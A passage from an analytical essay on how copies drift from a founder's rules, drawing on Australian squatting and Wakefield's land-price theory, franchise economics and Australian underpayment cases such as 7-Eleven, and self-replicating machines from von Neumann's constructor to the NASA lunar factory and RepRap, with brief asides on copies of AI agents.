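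In 1847 the squatters, whom the government had treated as trespassers eighteen years earlier, won most of what they wanted. An Order in Council, a decree made by the Queen on her ministers' advice, allowed leases of up to fourteen years in the unsettled districts and gave the leaseholder the sole right to buy the land during the lease. A witness told a committee that year that the effect would be to "give the lands over to the persons who now hold them".

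The British government meant its limits on settlement to hold, in that it turned away buyers who were ready to pay. But it had drawn the limits to save on the cost of government, and guarding hundreds of miles of boundary against mounted graziers would have cost far more than the limits saved, so it never paid for a serious attempt. The squatters departed from the founding rule, but the rulers had never wanted it enough to enforce it. Because both were true from the start, this is a weaker case of drift than Georgia.

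### Wakefield's "sufficient price"

In *A Letter from Sydney* (1829), Edward Gibbon Wakefield argued that governments could slow the scattering of settlers by charging more for land. Where land was nearly free, he wrote, labourers left their employers as soon as they arrived and set up on their own. Farms then lacked workers, and the population spread too thinly to support schools, churches or markets.

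Wakefield's remedy was a "sufficient price" for land, high enough to keep a new labourer working for wages for some years before he could buy a farm. The government would spend the proceeds on bringing out more labourers, who would replace him when he left and later buy land themselves. Wakefield wanted the colony to finance its own growth this way, with the price of land limiting the pace.

A simple formula gives the price per acre:

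P = s × y / a

Here s is what a labourer can save in a year, y is the number of years the founder wants him to work for wages, and a is the number of acres he needs for a farm. In an invented example, a labourer who saves £20 a year and needs eighty acres must work for four years if land is £1 an acre. The right price depends on wages, living costs and soil quality, as Wakefield accepted. He first suggested £2 an acre, then withdrew the figure. According to Lloyd Prichard's *Wakefield Changes His Mind About the "Sufficient Price"*, he later thought a government should raise the price when workers were too scarce and lower it when they were too plentiful.

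The price also affected who gained from the colony. Harris and La Croix (2020), in *Understanding the Gains to Capitalists from Colonization*, model output per worker as f(x), where x is the amount of land per worker. The wage is what remains after the landowner takes his share:

w = f(x) − x f′(x)

Each extra acre per worker adds less output than the one before, so f″(x) is negative and the wage rises by −x f″(x) for each extra acre. A government that sells less land per worker therefore lowers wages and passes the difference to landowners. Karl Marx had reached much the same conclusion in *Capital*, where he called the sufficient price a ransom that the worker paid for permission to leave wage labour. If this is right, settlers had a good reason to evade the limit on land, since it worked partly at their expense.

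New South Wales adopted some of this. From 1831 the government auctioned land at a minimum of five shillings an acre, instead of granting it, and used part of the money to bring in migrants. In 1838 Glenelg ordered the minimum raised to twelve shillings because the first price had not done enough to keep settlers from spreading out. Parliament raised the minimum to £1 in 1842.

The higher price had the opposite of its intended effect on sheep farmers. The colony's legislative committee of 1843 estimated that a sheep needed three acres, so a run for 5,000 sheep would cost £15,000 at £1 an acre. Interest at 8 percent would be 4s 10d per sheep each year, against a net return of a shilling at most. By the same arithmetic, even at the original price of five shillings an acre, the interest would have been more than a shilling per sheep. A newcomer who wanted to raise sheep therefore had to squat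 beyond the limits. The legislators had their own interest in cheap land, but a later committee noted that even Gipps's despatches showed an acre was not worth £1.

This was not quite a test of Wakefield's theory, because the government had combined a version of his price with a boundary he did not want. Mills points out that Wakefield opposed fixed limits on settlement and wanted buyers to choose land wherever they liked. He also favoured cheap grazing rights on unsold land, which is roughly what the squatters' licences provided.

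South Australia, which Parliament authorised in 1834 largely on Wakefield's principles, came closer. *Prices, Wages, and Welfare in Early Colonial South Australia, 1836-1850* (Harris and La Croix 2019) found little evidence of squatting in the colony's first two years, but attributes this to the settlers' need to stay near the market and their fear of conflict with Aboriginal people, so the price of land may have had little effect. When settlers arrived in November 1836, nobody had surveyed the land that investors had already bought in London. While farming was delayed, people speculated in one-acre town lots, whose price rose 59-fold by 1839. The money for migrants' passages ran out in 1840, and the British government had to bail the colony out in 1841. Land sales paid for large-scale migration again only after the discovery of copper.

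The New Zealand Company, which Wakefield helped to found, had a different problem because many of its buyers never came. Absentees bought 352 of the 432 country sections at Nelson and 595 of the 1,000 at Wellington. Labourers arrived to find too few employers, and the company's agents began to lease or sell them small plots to relieve unemployment. This gave labourers the early access to land that the sufficient price was supposed to prevent. Wakefield complained that nobody had given his system a fair trial. He had a point, but the system worked only if surveyors, investors and officials all followed it closely, which made it poorly suited to a frontier.

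### What Indigenous peoples lost

None of these limits made Indigenous peoples secure, and some were never meant to. Even if every grazier had obeyed the 1829 order, settlers would still have held the Nineteen Counties, which were all Aboriginal country. The Proclamation of 1763 reserved hunting grounds for Native nations, so when it failed they lost a protection they had at least on paper. At Fort Stanwix in 1768, the Six Nations of the Iroquois ceded land south of the Ohio River that the Shawnee used for hunting. The Shawnee had not agreed to the sale, and within six years they were at war with Virginia over it.

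At Port Phillip, Batman had offered knives, blankets and similar goods, plus a yearly rent in kind, for an area almost as large as an English county. The terms were very poor for the Aboriginal parties, who probably did not understand the treaty as a sale, but it did treat them as owners. Bourke voided the treaty because the Crown already claimed the land. The government then sold the land to settlers without recognising any Aboriginal title.

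Further inland, First Nations people fought for their country. In April 1838 warriors killed eight men driving livestock overland at Broken River, now Benalla in Victoria. Albury & District Historical Society's *A 'Most Furious Attack' at Broken River, 1838-39* (2025) records immediate reprisals by local pastoralists, after which Gipps looked for ways to support colonists beyond the limits. That June, stockmen at Myall Creek, also beyond the limits, murdered at least twenty-eight Aboriginal people, most of them women, children and old men. The government hanged seven of the killers, which was highly unusual. From 1839 a squatter could lose his licence for maliciously injuring an Aboriginal person, but a handful of commissioners policed huge districts where settlers were often the only witnesses a court would hear.

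South Australia's financial plan included taking land from the Aboriginal people, perhaps 10,000 to 14,000 of whom lived there when the colonists came. The government sold the land and used the proceeds to ship in workers to farm it. In their model of Wakefield's system, Harris and La Croix put the social cost of using the land for colonial farming at close to zero because nobody could move it elsewhere, but that holds only if one leaves out the people already living on it.

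## How franchise contracts pay copies to stay faithful

A franchisee is somewhere between a trading company's factor and a squatter. Like a squatter, a franchisee owns the business and keeps what it earns. But the franchisor owns the name the business trades under and can take it back, so a franchisee who breaks the rules has something to lose. The franchisor is the founder, each outlet is a copy, and the operating manual contains most of the founding rules.

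### The bargain

*Does Ownership Structure Influence Regulatory Behavior?* (Ji and Weil, 2009) describes the usual terms in American fast food. The contract runs for a set period, and the franchisee generally pays an upfront fee of $10,000 to $50,000. The franchisee then pays a royalty, typically about 6 percent of sales and as much as 12 percent at McDonald's, plus a smaller charge for advertising. The franchisee puts up the capital and keeps whatever profit is left. Franchisors charge a share of sales rather than profits because sales are much harder to hide. Franchisors can check sales, often by counting the supplies they sell to the outlet.

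A chain can also own its outlets and pay managers a salary. Michael and Bercovitz (2009), in *A strategic look at the organizational form of franchising*, point out that the chain has a principal-agent problem either way, and they trace the point to a 1978 article by Paul Rubin. But a salaried manager who lets the staff idle loses little, while an owner pays for every idle hour, so the chain has less need to watch how hard an owner works.

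The evidence broadly fits this account. Francine Lafontaine and Margaret Slade concluded in 1997 that chains franchise more of their outlets where monitoring is expensive. In a 1991 study that Ji and Weil discuss, Alan Krueger found that junior managers in company-owned fast-food restaurants earned about 9 percent more than those in franchised ones. He argued that the parent company paid extra because it could not supervise its staff as closely as an on-site owner could.

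An owner who keeps the profit has a reason to work hard, but not necessarily to follow the manual. Klein (1995) argues in *The economics of franchise contracts* that the contract deals with this by giving the franchisee extra income, which makes the agreement self-enforcing. Suppose an owner earns $90,000 a year from an outlet, could earn $60,000 elsewhere, and has ten years left on the contract. If breaking the rules saves $20,000 a year and the franchisor takes two years to find out, the owner gains $40,000 by cheating but risks losing the last eight years of extra income, or $240,000 ignoring interest. A chance of detection above about 17 percent is then enough to deter cheating. In Hejeebu's account of the East India Company, private trade plays the same role as the extra income. The upfront fee does not remove the deterrent, because the owner has already paid it and would still lose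 the extra income.

### Why an owner skimps on quality

Suppose an extra $1,000 a month of cleaning would raise an outlet's own sales by $2,000. It would also raise sales at the chain's other outlets by $1,750, because customers who find one outlet clean expect the same of the rest. Food and other running costs take 60 cents of each dollar of sales. A company that owned every outlet would earn $1,500 from the extra sales, for a gain of $500 after paying for the cleaning. A franchisee with one outlet and a 6 percent royalty would keep 34 cents of each extra dollar, or $680, and lose $320 a month by cleaning.

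The chain as a whole gains from spending c on quality if

m × (A + B) > c

but the owner gains only if

(m − r) × A > c

m is the share of each dollar of sales left after running costs, r is the royalty rate, A is the extra sales at the owner's outlet and B is the extra sales everywhere else. Most of the problem in the example comes from B, because the owner would earn only $800 even without a royalty. Economists say owners free-ride on the brand when they neglect quality and other outlets bear part of the loss. Ji and Weil describe an outlet beside a major highway, where few customers will ever return. Its owner loses little by serving them badly, but those customers may avoid the chain's other outlets.

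The royalty slightly weakens the owner's incentive to clean, but it gives the franchisor a reason to inspect. At 6 percent, the franchisor collects an extra $225 a month when the owner cleans, so it would pay up to that much to make sure of it. A franchisor who took a single payment at the start would have much less reason to inspect.

### Why the franchisor wants more outlets

A royalty on sales also gives the franchisor a reason to open outlets that existing owners would rather not have. In another invented example, a town's only outlet sells $1 million a year. Its owner earns $90,000 after paying running costs of 60 percent of sales, the 6 percent royalty, and $250,000 in fixed costs such as rent. The franchisor then sells a second franchise across town. Total sales rise to $1.5 million, split evenly between the two outlets.

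| | One outlet | Two outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Total sales | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Profit per owner | $90,000 | $5,000 |
| Franchisor's royalty | $60,000 | $90,000 |
| Owners and franchisor together | $150,000 | $100,000 |

The franchisor gains $30,000 a year and another upfront fee, while everyone combined loses $50,000. If a third outlet raised total sales to $1.65 million, the royalty would rise again, but each owner would lose $63,000 a year. The franchisor has reason to keep selling franchises until nobody will buy another, and an inexperienced buyer may not foresee that a new outlet won't break even. A developer that took a share of the revenue from an AI agent's copies would have a similar reason to want too many of them.

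Owners can protect themselves by insisting on an exclusive territory. A royalty on profits would also align the two sides' interests more closely, but then the franchisor would have to audit every owner's costs.

### Evidence from kitchens and payrolls

The best test of free-riding comes from Los Angeles County, where health inspectors score restaurants out of 100. They take off five points for a food temperature violation and three for evidence of cockroaches. Before 1998, customers almost never saw the scores, and inspectors could not issue fines. From January 1998, each inspection produced a letter grade to display in the restaurant's window. Jin and Leslie's *Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene* compares hygiene before and after the change, using 127,111 inspections of 24,304 restaurants.

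Before the grades were introduced, chain restaurants scored about 3.7 points higher than comparable independents, so a shared name encouraged cleanliness. But within the same chain, franchised outlets scored about 0.7 points lower than company-owned ones. At Burger King the raw gap was 4.9 points. Once customers could see the grades, the average gap became negligible, and Burger King's fell to 0.1. Free-riding is the most likely explanation, because outlets of one chain should have similar cleaning costs whoever owns them, and a gap caused by costs would have persisted after the grades appeared.

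Some of the evidence contradicts free-riding, which predicts that scores fall when franchisees take over company-owned restaurants. At 20 restaurants that made this switch before the grades came in, the average score rose from 78.9 to 83.2. Scores also rose, by less, at 34 restaurants that switched in the opposite direction. Jin and Leslie suggest that new owners of either kind tend to make improvements. The free-riding effect is also small. Franchised outlets kept most of the chains' advantage over independents, and the average score for all restaurants rose by nearly 13 points after the grades came in.

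Customers cannot see an outlet's payroll, so underpaid wages may be harder to fix this way. Ji and Weil studied 1,768 federal investigations at the twenty largest American fast-food brands between 2001 and 2005. They measured back wages, the difference between what the law required and what workers received. They estimated that franchised outlets owed at least $4,265 more per investigation than comparable company-owned ones, about four times the average amount owed. This estimate comes from a statistical model designed for data in which many outlets owe nothing, not from a plain difference between two averages, so its direction is more trustworthy than its size. Inspectors also choose many of their targets because they expect violations, which makes the sample unrepresentative. The published version, *The Impact of Franchising on Labor Standards Compliance* (Ji and Weil, 2015), still reports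 far higher levels of violation at franchised outlets.

Ji and Weil favour free-riding as the explanation, but they list others. An owner of a few outlets may run less risk of an investigation than a company with hundreds. Owners also pay royalties on sales whatever their costs, which gives them a strong reason to cut costs. The agreements made the franchisee responsible for obeying labour law, and the franchisors did not explicitly monitor or punish violations. A franchisor paid on sales loses nothing directly when an owner underpays the staff, so it has much less reason to check wages than to inspect the kitchen.

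### Whether exact copying helps the outlet

A franchisor would have less enforcing to do if following the manual made each outlet more profitable. Sidney Winter, Gabriel Szulanski, Dimo Ringov and Robert Jensen tested something close to this premise in an American chain that sold photocopying, office supplies and business services. The 2007 version of their study, described in MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Replicate Success*, covered nearly 2,500 outlets that opened between 1991 and 2001. Of these, 111 closed during the period, after 3.4 years on average.

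Headquarters recommended twelve products and the share of sales each should bring in, from 36 percent for the most important down to 2 percent. The researchers measured how far each outlet's sales departed from this mix. After allowing for an outlet's size, growth, ownership changes and nearby competitors, they found that one standard deviation more departure (a large but not extreme difference) doubled its risk of failing. Selling more products not on the list also doubled the risk.

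This is good evidence that departure and failure go together, but weaker evidence that departure causes failure. An outlet with too few customers for the standard products might try others out of desperation. Controlling for growth makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The final paper, *Reproducing Knowledge* (2012), also lacked data on costs, so it could not show whether some departures raised profits at surviving outlets.

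Jensen also studied a case closer to true self-propagation. Mail Boxes Etc., a chain of postal and business service shops, sold "master licensees" the right to build a network of franchises in a country, and gave them a 52-week plan with 335 steps. According to BYU News' *When innovation hurts*, he compared how closely licensees in 23 countries followed the plan with how many shops they opened. Following 33 more steps was associated with opening about 20 more shops over eight years. Twenty-three networks is a small sample for such a precise figure, and capable licensees may have been better at both following plans and opening shops.

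Jensen's explanation is that every step is there for a reason, but nobody knows for sure which steps matter, so a licensee who changes one early on takes a risk. The licensee in Austria thought the market was too different from America's and recruited more sophisticated franchisees. They wanted higher returns than the business could give them, and growth slowed. The Canadian licensee had similar doubts but copied the plan exactly for four years before adapting it, and built the chain's second-largest network. Jensen found that after eight years the benefit of having copied faded and suiting the local market became more important.

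### Changes worth copying

Some of McDonald's best-known products began with franchisees. Lou Groen introduced the Filet-O-Fish in Cincinnati in 1962 because many of his customers were Catholics who avoided meat on Fridays. Jim Delligatti first sold the Big Mac in Uniontown, Pennsylvania, in 1967, and Herb Peterson developed the Egg McMuffin in Santa Barbara, California, in the early 1970s. These would have been cases of beneficial drift if McDonald's had not adopted them. They are also the successes, and nobody keeps a comparable list of local inventions that failed.

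An owner has too little reason to develop new items, as with cleaning, because much of the benefit goes to other outlets. Suppose a trial costs $20,000 and has a one-in-ten chance of producing an item that adds $10,000 a year to the profit of any outlet that sells it. A single owner expects to gain $1,000 a year, which hardly justifies the cost. A chain of 1,000 outlets expects to gain $1 million a year, so it should be willing to pay for many failed trials.

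The chain still has to find out whether an idea that worked in one town will work in others. Trying it in a few outlets first limits the damage if it fails, and comparing those outlets with similar ones that don't sell the item helps show whether the item or a good season raised sales. The Big Mac sold around Pittsburgh before McDonald's put it on menus nationwide in 1968. Some trials were less careful. Groen later said that Ray Kroc, who ran McDonald's, agreed to test the fish sandwich against his own idea, a slice of pineapple on a bun, on a Good Friday, a day that strongly favored fish.

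Once a franchisor adds a successful item to the manual, an outlet that sells it is following the founding rules. In *Managing Reverse Knowledge Flows in Routine Replication Programs*, Kandora (2018) lists regularly adding local experience through set procedures among the influences researchers have found on how organisations copy their routines. This process depends on owners reporting what they have tried. *The Exploration Phase of Replication Strategies* found that departures from the format can be a side effect of attempts to pass local lessons back to the centre. A franchisor that punished every departure would therefore hear about fewer of the useful ones.

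### 7-Eleven in Australia

The 7-Eleven chain in Australia had a detailed manual, regular audits and fortnightly visits from district managers, yet many store owners were cheating their workers. According to an inquiry report by the country's workplace regulator (Fair Work Ombudsman, 2016), the franchisor took 57 percent of each store's gross profit (sales less the cost of the goods) and paid the rent and some utilities, while the owners paid the staff. Wages and related costs made up about 85 percent of the owners' expenses, so cutting them may have been the only way to save much money.

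The inquiry modelled a small store with sales of 2.2 million Australian dollars and a gross profit of $660,000. The franchisor took $376,200. After a minimum payroll of $160,000 and other costs, the owner had about $112,000 for fifty hours of shift work a week. The store would have cost at least $500,000, and the owner had to repay the loan for it out of the $112,000. More than thirty 7-Elevens operated in central Melbourne, and the agreements that inspectors read did not appear to protect any owner's territory.

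Some stores avoided losses only by illegally underpaying their staff. One reported a profit of about $34,000 in a year when it underpaid staff by about $75,000, so at legal wages it would have lost about $40,000. The owner later sold the store for roughly what it had cost, and the franchisor collected a fee of about $100,000 on the sale. The franchisor insisted that its system had never depended on underpayment, but a store that should have failed stayed open and kept paying the franchisor its share.

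The franchisor's payroll system rejected hourly rates below the legal minimum, so owners who paid less entered fewer hours than their staff had worked. A worker who did 20 hours at $15 was recorded as working 12.96 hours at $23.15, which comes to the same $300. Twice a year auditors checked that stores had posted rosters and completed timesheets, but before July 2015 they apparently did not compare these with the wages. Some owners put up false rosters in weeks when they expected an audit.

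False records had misled the regulator too. In 2009 and 2010 it audited 56 stores using their own paperwork, and 70 percent appeared to comply. In September 2014 inspectors arrived unannounced at 20 stores on a Saturday night, questioned the staff and later compared their answers with payrolls and security footage. Only one store's records fully matched the inspectors' findings. Many of the workers were international students whose visas limited them to 40 hours a fortnight. Those who had worked longer feared losing their visas if they complained, which kept the chance of detection low.

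The threat of termination was also weaker than Klein's theory requires. The company's chairman, Russell Withers, told a Senate committee that an owner who repaid the wages had cured the breach, so the franchisor could not end the contract. Australia's competition regulator agreed that this was generally true, except in cases of fraud where the agreement allowed termination. An owner who expected only to repay the wages he had withheld had little reason to stop underpaying his staff.

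The Canberra Times' *7-Eleven lifts its game after pay debacle* reports that 7-Eleven eventually repaid 4,043 workers $173.6 million, including interest and pension contributions, or about $43,000 each. Eleven court cases produced a little over $1.8 million in penalties. Allan Fels, a former head of the competition regulator, thought the company owed another $100 million to $200 million, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Australia* (2020). The company had said it intended to process every claim.

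### Making the franchisor answer for its outlets

In 2017 the Australian parliament changed franchisors' incentives by adding section 558B to the Fair Work Act. A franchisor can now be liable when a franchisee underpays workers or keeps false records, if the franchisor knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that this or something similar would happen. The franchisor is not liable if it took reasonable steps to prevent the violation. A court may consider the franchisor's size, its control over the franchisee, and its arrangements for training, auditing and handling complaints. Because the test includes what a franchisor should have known, choosing not to monitor franchisees is a poor defence. Having little control over them is a better defence, so the law could lead some franchisors to loosen control instead of improving it.

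The regulator first used the provision in court against 85 Degrees, a chain of bakery cafes. The Fair Work Ombudsman's *85 Degrees franchisor penalised $1.44 million* (2024) reports that nine workers at franchised outlets in Sydney were underpaid a total of $32,321 in 2019. The $1.44 million penalty was about 45 times that sum, and the company had been in trouble over pay before. Justice Robert Bromwich wanted to deter other franchisors. He reasoned that owners who underpay gain an immediate advantage over those who obey the law. Without severe penalties, he said, "compliance virtue becomes a commercial vice". Selection among outlets therefore favours underpayment, and the fine is meant to make the franchisor counteract it. 85 Degrees had already abandoned its Australian business, so the fine came too late to reform the company.

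A later case made it easier to hold a franchisor responsible when a franchisee's records are missing. The regulator alleged that three Bakers Delight shops in Tasmania had underpaid their staff and that the franchisor was liable for $642,162 of the underpayments. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Franchisors on notice*, the regulator alleged that an audit had alerted the franchisor to underpayments in 2019 and that the franchisor then did too little. The franchisee had gone into liquidation. Another provision of the 2017 reforms requires an employer who fails to keep proper pay records to disprove a worker's claim. Bakers Delight argued that the regulator could not use this provision against a franchisor.

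In *Bakers Delight Holdings Ltd v Fair Work Ombudsman* (2025), three judges of the Federal Court of Australia rejected the argument. If the regulator proves the franchisee's breach that way, it need not prove the breach again against the franchisor. The ruling did not decide whether Bakers Delight was liable, and the company disputed that the law covered it. In the earlier case, the Federal Court's *Fair Work Ombudsman v 85 Degrees Coffee Australia Pty Ltd* (2024), 85 Degrees had admitted its breaches. Neither judgment therefore shows how much monitoring a franchisor must do to have taken reasonable steps. That question would also matter if legislators made developers liable for what copies of their AI agents do.

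## Replicating fabricators and their dependence on outside parts

Every replicating fabricator built so far needs parts that it cannot make. Whoever supplies those parts can limit the number of copies, at least until another supplier appears or a later version of the machine can make the parts itself. A franchisor's power over an outlet comes instead from the brand, which the outlet uses but does not own.

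### Von Neumann's constructor

It seems natural that a machine can only build something simpler than itself, since it must contain a description of its product as well as the equipment to carry that description out. Living things are an obvious exception. To explain how a machine could be one too, von Neumann, in *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, combined three devices:

- a constructor, A, which builds whatever machine its instructions describe
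- a copier, B, which duplicates any instructions it receives
- a controller, C, which runs A and then B, puts the duplicate instructions into the new machine and sets it loose

Von Neumann called the constructor, copier, and controller together D, and the instructions describing them I_D. Once I_D is inserted into D, the combination can reproduce. The constructor follows I_D to build a second D, the copier duplicates I_D, and the controller inserts the duplicate into the new D.

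The machine has to both carry out the instructions I_D and copy them. If it only carried them out, it would build a D with an empty instruction slot, which could build nothing further, and if it only copied them, it would produce no machines. Making the instructions describe themselves as well as D wouldn't help, because that description would have to contain another description of itself, and so on without end. Copying avoids this problem because the copier doesn't interpret what it copies, just as a photocopier can duplicate a page of Greek.

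A machine can replicate without a stored description of itself. Freitas and Gilbreath cite designs by Richard Laing, who led the NASA team on replicating systems, for machines that start with almost no information about their own structure and reproduce by inspecting themselves. But according to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, von Neumann wanted to know what a machine needs in order to evolve through inherited variation, rather than the simplest way to replicate.

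He also considered a machine whose instructions describe both D and some product, F, so that it makes F as well as copies of itself. He expected a random change to the instructions to be fatal usually. But if the change is in the part that describes F, the machine can still reproduce, and all its descendants will make the altered product. Such changes are awkward for a founder, who presumably built the machine to make F, because they can persist, whereas errors in the copying machinery tend to prevent reproduction and so die out.

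### How closure limits growth

Von Neumann's machine could pick all its parts out of the "sea" around it. He thought that about a dozen kinds of part would be enough, but admitted that the number depends on how much each part does. Freitas and Gilbreath give an extreme case, a robot that "reproduces" by putting a fuse into another robot that is complete except for the fuse. A real machine has to import the parts it cannot make, so how fast it can multiply depends on its closure, the share of its parts that it makes itself.

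Suppose a machine weighs 100 tonnes, has 95 percent closure by mass and can build one copy a year. Each copy then needs 5 tonnes of imports. If the founder ships S tonnes a year, the number of new copies per year cannot exceed

S / ((1 − c) × M)

where c is closure and M is the mass of one machine. With shipments of 50 tonnes a year, the limit is ten. The machines double for four years, from one to sixteen. In the fifth year they could build sixteen more, but have imports for only ten, and from then on the population grows by ten a year however large it gets. The table shows the effect of different levels of closure, assuming that nobody stockpiles unused imports.

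| Closure by mass | Imports per copy | Most new machines per year | Machines after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 tonnes | 5 | 93 |
| 95% | 5 tonnes | 10 | 176 |
| 99% | 1 tonne | 50 | 764 |
| 100% | none | no limit | 1,048,576 |

Going from 90 to 99 percent makes the population about eight times larger, and going from 99 to 100 percent makes it more than a thousand times larger again. These figures assume a fixed supply of outside parts. If the machines earn money and someone will sell them parts, imports can grow with the population and growth stays exponential.

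Closure by mass predicts freight costs well, but it is a poor measure of how much a machine depends on outside parts. A machine that makes everything except one ten-gram chip has nearly perfect closure by mass, yet it cannot produce a working copy without that chip.

Full closure is hard because every machine added to make a missing part has parts of its own. Suppose a factory has 1,000 kinds of part, the equipment to make them adds 500 new kinds, the equipment to make those adds 250, and so on. The total approaches 2,000. If each kind adds 0.9 new kinds on average, the total approaches 10,000, and if each adds one or more, the list never ends. Freitas and Gilbreath concluded that complete closure is possible in principle, since the world's industry as a whole makes all the machines it uses, but they noted that nobody knows how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be.

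### NASA's lunar factory

The NASA summer study of 1980 was the most detailed attempt of its time to design a machine with full closure. A "seed" of 100 tonnes, about what four Apollo missions could have landed, would unpack itself on the Moon into a disc 120 metres across. Robots would strip-mine the soil around it and pave the ground with cast basalt. The factory would separate the soil into its elements, make parts from them and assemble the parts. A roof of solar cells would supply about 1.7 megawatts. After a year of setting up, the factory would make 100 tonnes of its own components per year, enough for one copy.

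The team chose the mass and replication time partly because similar figures had appeared in earlier studies and public speeches, then checked that its rough component estimates were consistent with them. It called the numbers "only crude estimates". The years are working years, and each takes two calendar years in the study's growth table, presumably because a solar-powered factory would be idle during the lunar night.

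The study's most striking forecast is that output could reach about a million tonnes a year in ten working years, which is twenty calendar years. The forecast also assumes that all existing factories cooperate perfectly on each new one, which speeds up growth in the same way as compounding interest continuously instead of once a year. If each factory builds only its own copy, output after ten working years is 51,200 tonnes.

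The economic case was simple. If the seed costs X and the interest rate is i, the investment has grown to X(1 + i)^20 after twenty years without any sales. If a factory makes goods worth a fraction α of its own cost each year, a thousandfold larger one repays the debt in

(1 + i)^20 / (1000 × α) years

At 10 percent interest, even a factory that produced goods worth 1 percent of its cost each year would repay the investment in eight months. The calculation assumes that customers would buy a thousand times as much at the same price, and Freitas and Gilbreath conceded that flooding a market would lower prices and profits.

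Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had settled for 90 to 96 percent closure. Freitas and Merkle (2004) emphasise in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that the NASA team aimed for 100 percent in materials, parts and energy, though not necessarily in information, since people on Earth could still direct the work. The team's design included a 7-tonne chip-making plant. It reached full closure in materials, on paper, by eliminating the need for exotic elements until only eighteen elements remained.

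Freitas and Zachary (1981) explain why the number of elements matters so much. The soil a factory must process per kilogram of machine, to get enough of one element, is

R = O / (E × I)

The kilograms of soil needed to supply an element for each kilogram of machine are O/(I × E), where O is the element's share of the machine, I is its share of the soil and E is the fraction the factory extracts, assumed to be 0.93. Lunar soil in the dark plains is 13.2 percent iron, so a machine that was half iron would need about 4 kilograms of soil per kilogram of its mass. The same soil has only 14.4 parts of copper per million, so if copper made up just 1 percent of the machine, the figure would be about 750 kilograms. For a 100-tonne copy, importing one tonne of copper would save digging up nearly 75,000 tonnes of soil.

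The study's totals follow the same pattern. Full closure required 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine with the eighteen-element design, and 2,984 with an 84-element list based on what American industry consumed. Either design could exceed 90 percent closure with 14 kilograms or less. Freitas and Zachary concluded that it might well be cheaper to stop at 90 to 95 percent and import the rest as "vitamins", the field's term for parts or materials that a machine needs but cannot make.

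Nobody has built the factory. *Self-Replication Technology for Ubiquitous Space Exploration* (2024) proposes launching a seed of only 10 tonnes and letting it grow to 100 tonnes before it replicates. That would reduce launch costs, but a smaller seed has to make more of its own equipment before it can copy itself.

### RepRap and the desktop printer

The best-known attempt to build a replicating fabricator on Earth is the RepRap project, which the engineer Adrian Bowyer started at the University of Bath. RepRap is a 3D printer that builds objects, including many of its own parts, from thin layers of molten plastic. *The Self-replicating Rapid Prototyper: Manufacturing for the Masses* (Bowyer, 2006) describes the planned machine as an instance of von Neumann's constructor. According to RepRap's website, the project's founding rule was to create and give away a useful machine that, among other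 things, lets its owner cheaply and easily make another one for someone else.

According to The Engineer's *Machine copies itself*, the RepRap prototype made most of its own printed parts. Vik Olliver, a team member in Auckland, printed and assembled them. RepRap's website put the self-made share at 70 percent and described plans to raise it by printing electric circuits, though not chips. A Bath thesis, *Towards a self-manufacturing rapid prototyping machine* (2009), set 94 percent as the threshold for an "assisted" self-replicating machine. It described motors, heating elements and some electronics as parts such machines were unlikely to make until the far future. These percentages depend on what one counts. Screws, for example, make up a large share of a printer's parts but a small share of its cost.

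Sells, Smith and colleagues wrote in *RepRap* that every part the machine could not print was a standard component available everywhere in the world. RepRap's designers did not try to use these parts as a means of control. Each copy also depended on somebody wanting to build it, because the owner supplied the labour.

Jones, Haufe and colleagues (2011), in *RepRap*, estimated that there were about 4,500 of the machines after two and a half years. If they had all descended from a single printer, the population would have doubled roughly every eleven weeks. But not every machine was printed by an earlier one. In Hackaday's *Getting It Right by Getting It Wrong* (2016), a hobbyist recalls helping to buy one of the first few in the United States, a model called Darwin, whose acrylic pieces had been cut from sheets.

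RepRap owners changed the design as they copied it. The Mendel model replaced the Darwin, and Josef Prusa, a young Czech enthusiast, produced a variant called the Prusa Mendel. Companies began to sell printers based on these designs, and buying a mass-produced one cost much less than building one. By 2016, a Hackaday writer judged, an "infinitesimal percentage" of RepRap owners were printing other printers.

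Suppose the motors, electronics and other bought parts for a 3D printer cost $250 in small quantities, the plastic for its printed parts costs $20, and assembly takes fifteen hours. If a factory sells a similar printer for $300, an owner who builds one instead saves $30, or $2 for each hour of work. Printing a larger share of the parts would save little more, because plastic parts account for little of the cost.

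Some of the companies then stopped sharing their designs. MakerBot, which members of the RepRap community helped found in New York, at first published the plans for its printers. In 2012 it released the Replicator 2 without publishing its design, and Zach Smith, a co-founder who had already left, objected publicly.

Josef Průša, the founder of Prusa Research, stayed committed to open hardware for longer, and has the open-source logo tattooed on his arm. In July 2025, he wrote that open hardware in 3D printing "is dead – you just don't know it yet" (Fabbaloo, *Josef Průša Declares Open Hardware Desktop 3D Printing "Dead"*, 2025). He complained that Chinese companies were filing patents on every small variation of existing methods. He also blamed Chinese government subsidies (Tom's Hardware, *'Open hardware desktop 3D printing is dead'*). TechRadar's *Prusa CEO declares "open hardware desktop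 3D printing is dead"* reported that he was now guarding his own designs closely.

Prusa competes with the companies he criticised, and some disputed his account. thea.codes' *Prusa has learned nothing* argued that he had himself abandoned open hardware with the CORE One printer, and had misunderstood why his company was struggling after a rival, Bambu Lab, disrupted the market in 2022. Fabbaloo's *Is Open Hardware in 3D Printing Losing Ground to Commercial Systems?* (2025) answered "yes and no".

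*History of desktop 3D printing* (Darwin's Theories Blog, January 2026) traces consumer 3D printers back to RepRap. RepRap's descendants spread widely, but mostly because factories made them. Hardly any owners made a machine for someone else, so the printers drifted from the rule that every owner should be able to. If the aim was to put manufacturing into ordinary people's hands, though, the result is much closer to success, and cheap factory-made printers probably did more for that aim than home replication would have. The designs that spread were the ones people would buy, and few buyers cared whether a printer could print another.

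The move to closed designs is harder to call a success, because it takes away the owner's freedom to copy and change the machine. The project had given its design away and asked for nothing in return, so Bowyer could do little about the move. Unlike a franchisor, the project had no licence, brand or supply of parts to withdraw.

Printers still print printers at Prusa's own company. Raspberry Pi's *Meet Josef Průša* shows Průša among machines "busy printing more printers". As the founder, he owns every copy and decides when to make another, so the machines add to the factory's output but don't spread by themselves.

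### Keeping the founder in the loop

A founder who wants more control than Bowyer had can withhold a part. Freitas and Gilbreath suggested that a manufacturer might sell "mule" factories, which make goods but lack some program or process needed for replication. They expected a black market in "bootstrap kits" that would supply the missing element, and doubted that any government or company could hold back the spread of replicating factories for long.

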